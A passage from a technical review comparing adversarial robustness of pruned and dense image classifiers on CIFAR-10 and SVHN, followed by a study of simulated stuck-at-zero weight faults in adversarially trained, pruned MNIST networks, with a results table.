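On CIFAR-10, deleting 90% of the weights left the two residual networks about as robust as before, with differences smaller than the standard deviations between runs (about 0.7 points). VGG16 lost at least three points and regained them in fine-tuning. With S2AP, all three fine-tuned networks ended one or two points above the dense ones, and most of that gain came after the deletion.

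The dense networks did not get the additional 100 epochs of training or the sharpness penalty on the weights, which other researchers developed to make dense networks more robust. The S2AP study also chose the size of the score changes based on the resulting robust accuracy. The small gains on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence that a sparse network can be more robust than an equally well-trained dense one.

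SVHN is the main exception. With HARP, deletion alone raised the ResNet18's robust accuracy by about seven points, far more than the variation between runs, but fine-tuning then reduced it to below its original level. A possible explanation is overfitting, which lowers robust accuracy late in training and also affected the tests of CIFS. The mask search may have undone some of this damage, and the 100 epochs of fine-tuning may have caused it again. If so, stopping the original training earlier could have produced a similar gain without pruning. The paper reports no clean accuracy for the networks before fine-tuning, so deletion could also have gained some of the robust accuracy by lowering clean accuracy.

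Another exception is closer to the pruning of inactive units because it involves whole channels. When channel pruning reduced the number of arithmetic operations to a quarter, VGG16 had 47.37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with HARP and 48.18% with S2AP, compared with 45.09% for the dense network. At a fifteenth of the operations, robust accuracy was about 37% with either method, roughly 8 points below the dense network. But in the earlier benchmark, a VGG16 had only 40.01% robust accuracy after HARP removed filters at 50% sparsity. Differences in training between the two studies evidently affect robust accuracy by more than the 2 to 3 points gained at a quarter of the operations.

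The S2AP study also pruned a small vision transformer, apparently for the first time in work on adversarial pruning. At 20% sparsity, the model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26.45% with HYDRA and 27.85% with S2AP. There is no figure for the unpruned model to compare these with.

### Random deletion in a robust network

Faulty hardware can also delete weights. In a stuck-at-zero fault, the circuit that stores a weight fails and the weight permanently becomes zero. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, simulated such faults in a small convolutional network for MNIST. They trained the network adversarially, removed up to 80% of its weights, smallest first, and retrained it. They then set random fractions of the remaining weights to zero without further training.

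The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.3, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Weights pruned | PGD, no faults | PGD, 40% faults | Clean images, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.17% ± 0.92 | 60.47% ± 29.54 | 70.41% ± 31.10 |
| 20% | 92.25% ± 1.52 | 71.07% ± 10.55 | 80.89% ± 13.83 |
| 40% | 91.26% ± 1.27 | 81.07% ± 4.67 | 93.60% ± 1.36 |
| 60% | 92.32% ± 1.27 | 78.95% ± 7.37 | 89.10% ± 7.02 |
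| 80% | 89.59% ± 1.28 | 54.82% ± 17.83 | 72.36% ± 16.96 |

Without faults, pruning made little difference to robustness. Networks with 40% or 60% of their weights pruned seemed to tolerate faults best, but the runs varied too much to be sure. Adversarially trained networks tolerated faults less well than ordinary ones, and the gap was clear once more than a fifth of the weights had failed. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that faults move the carefully placed decision boundary back towards the images.

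A stuck-at-zero fault has the same effect as pruning a random weight without retraining. In the unpruned network, such faults in a random 40% of the weights lowered average accuracy under PGD by about 31 points. When Dangarikar and Merkel instead removed the smallest 40% and retrained the network, this accuracy did not change. The network could do without many of its weights, but only because they chose which ones to remove and retrained the rest.
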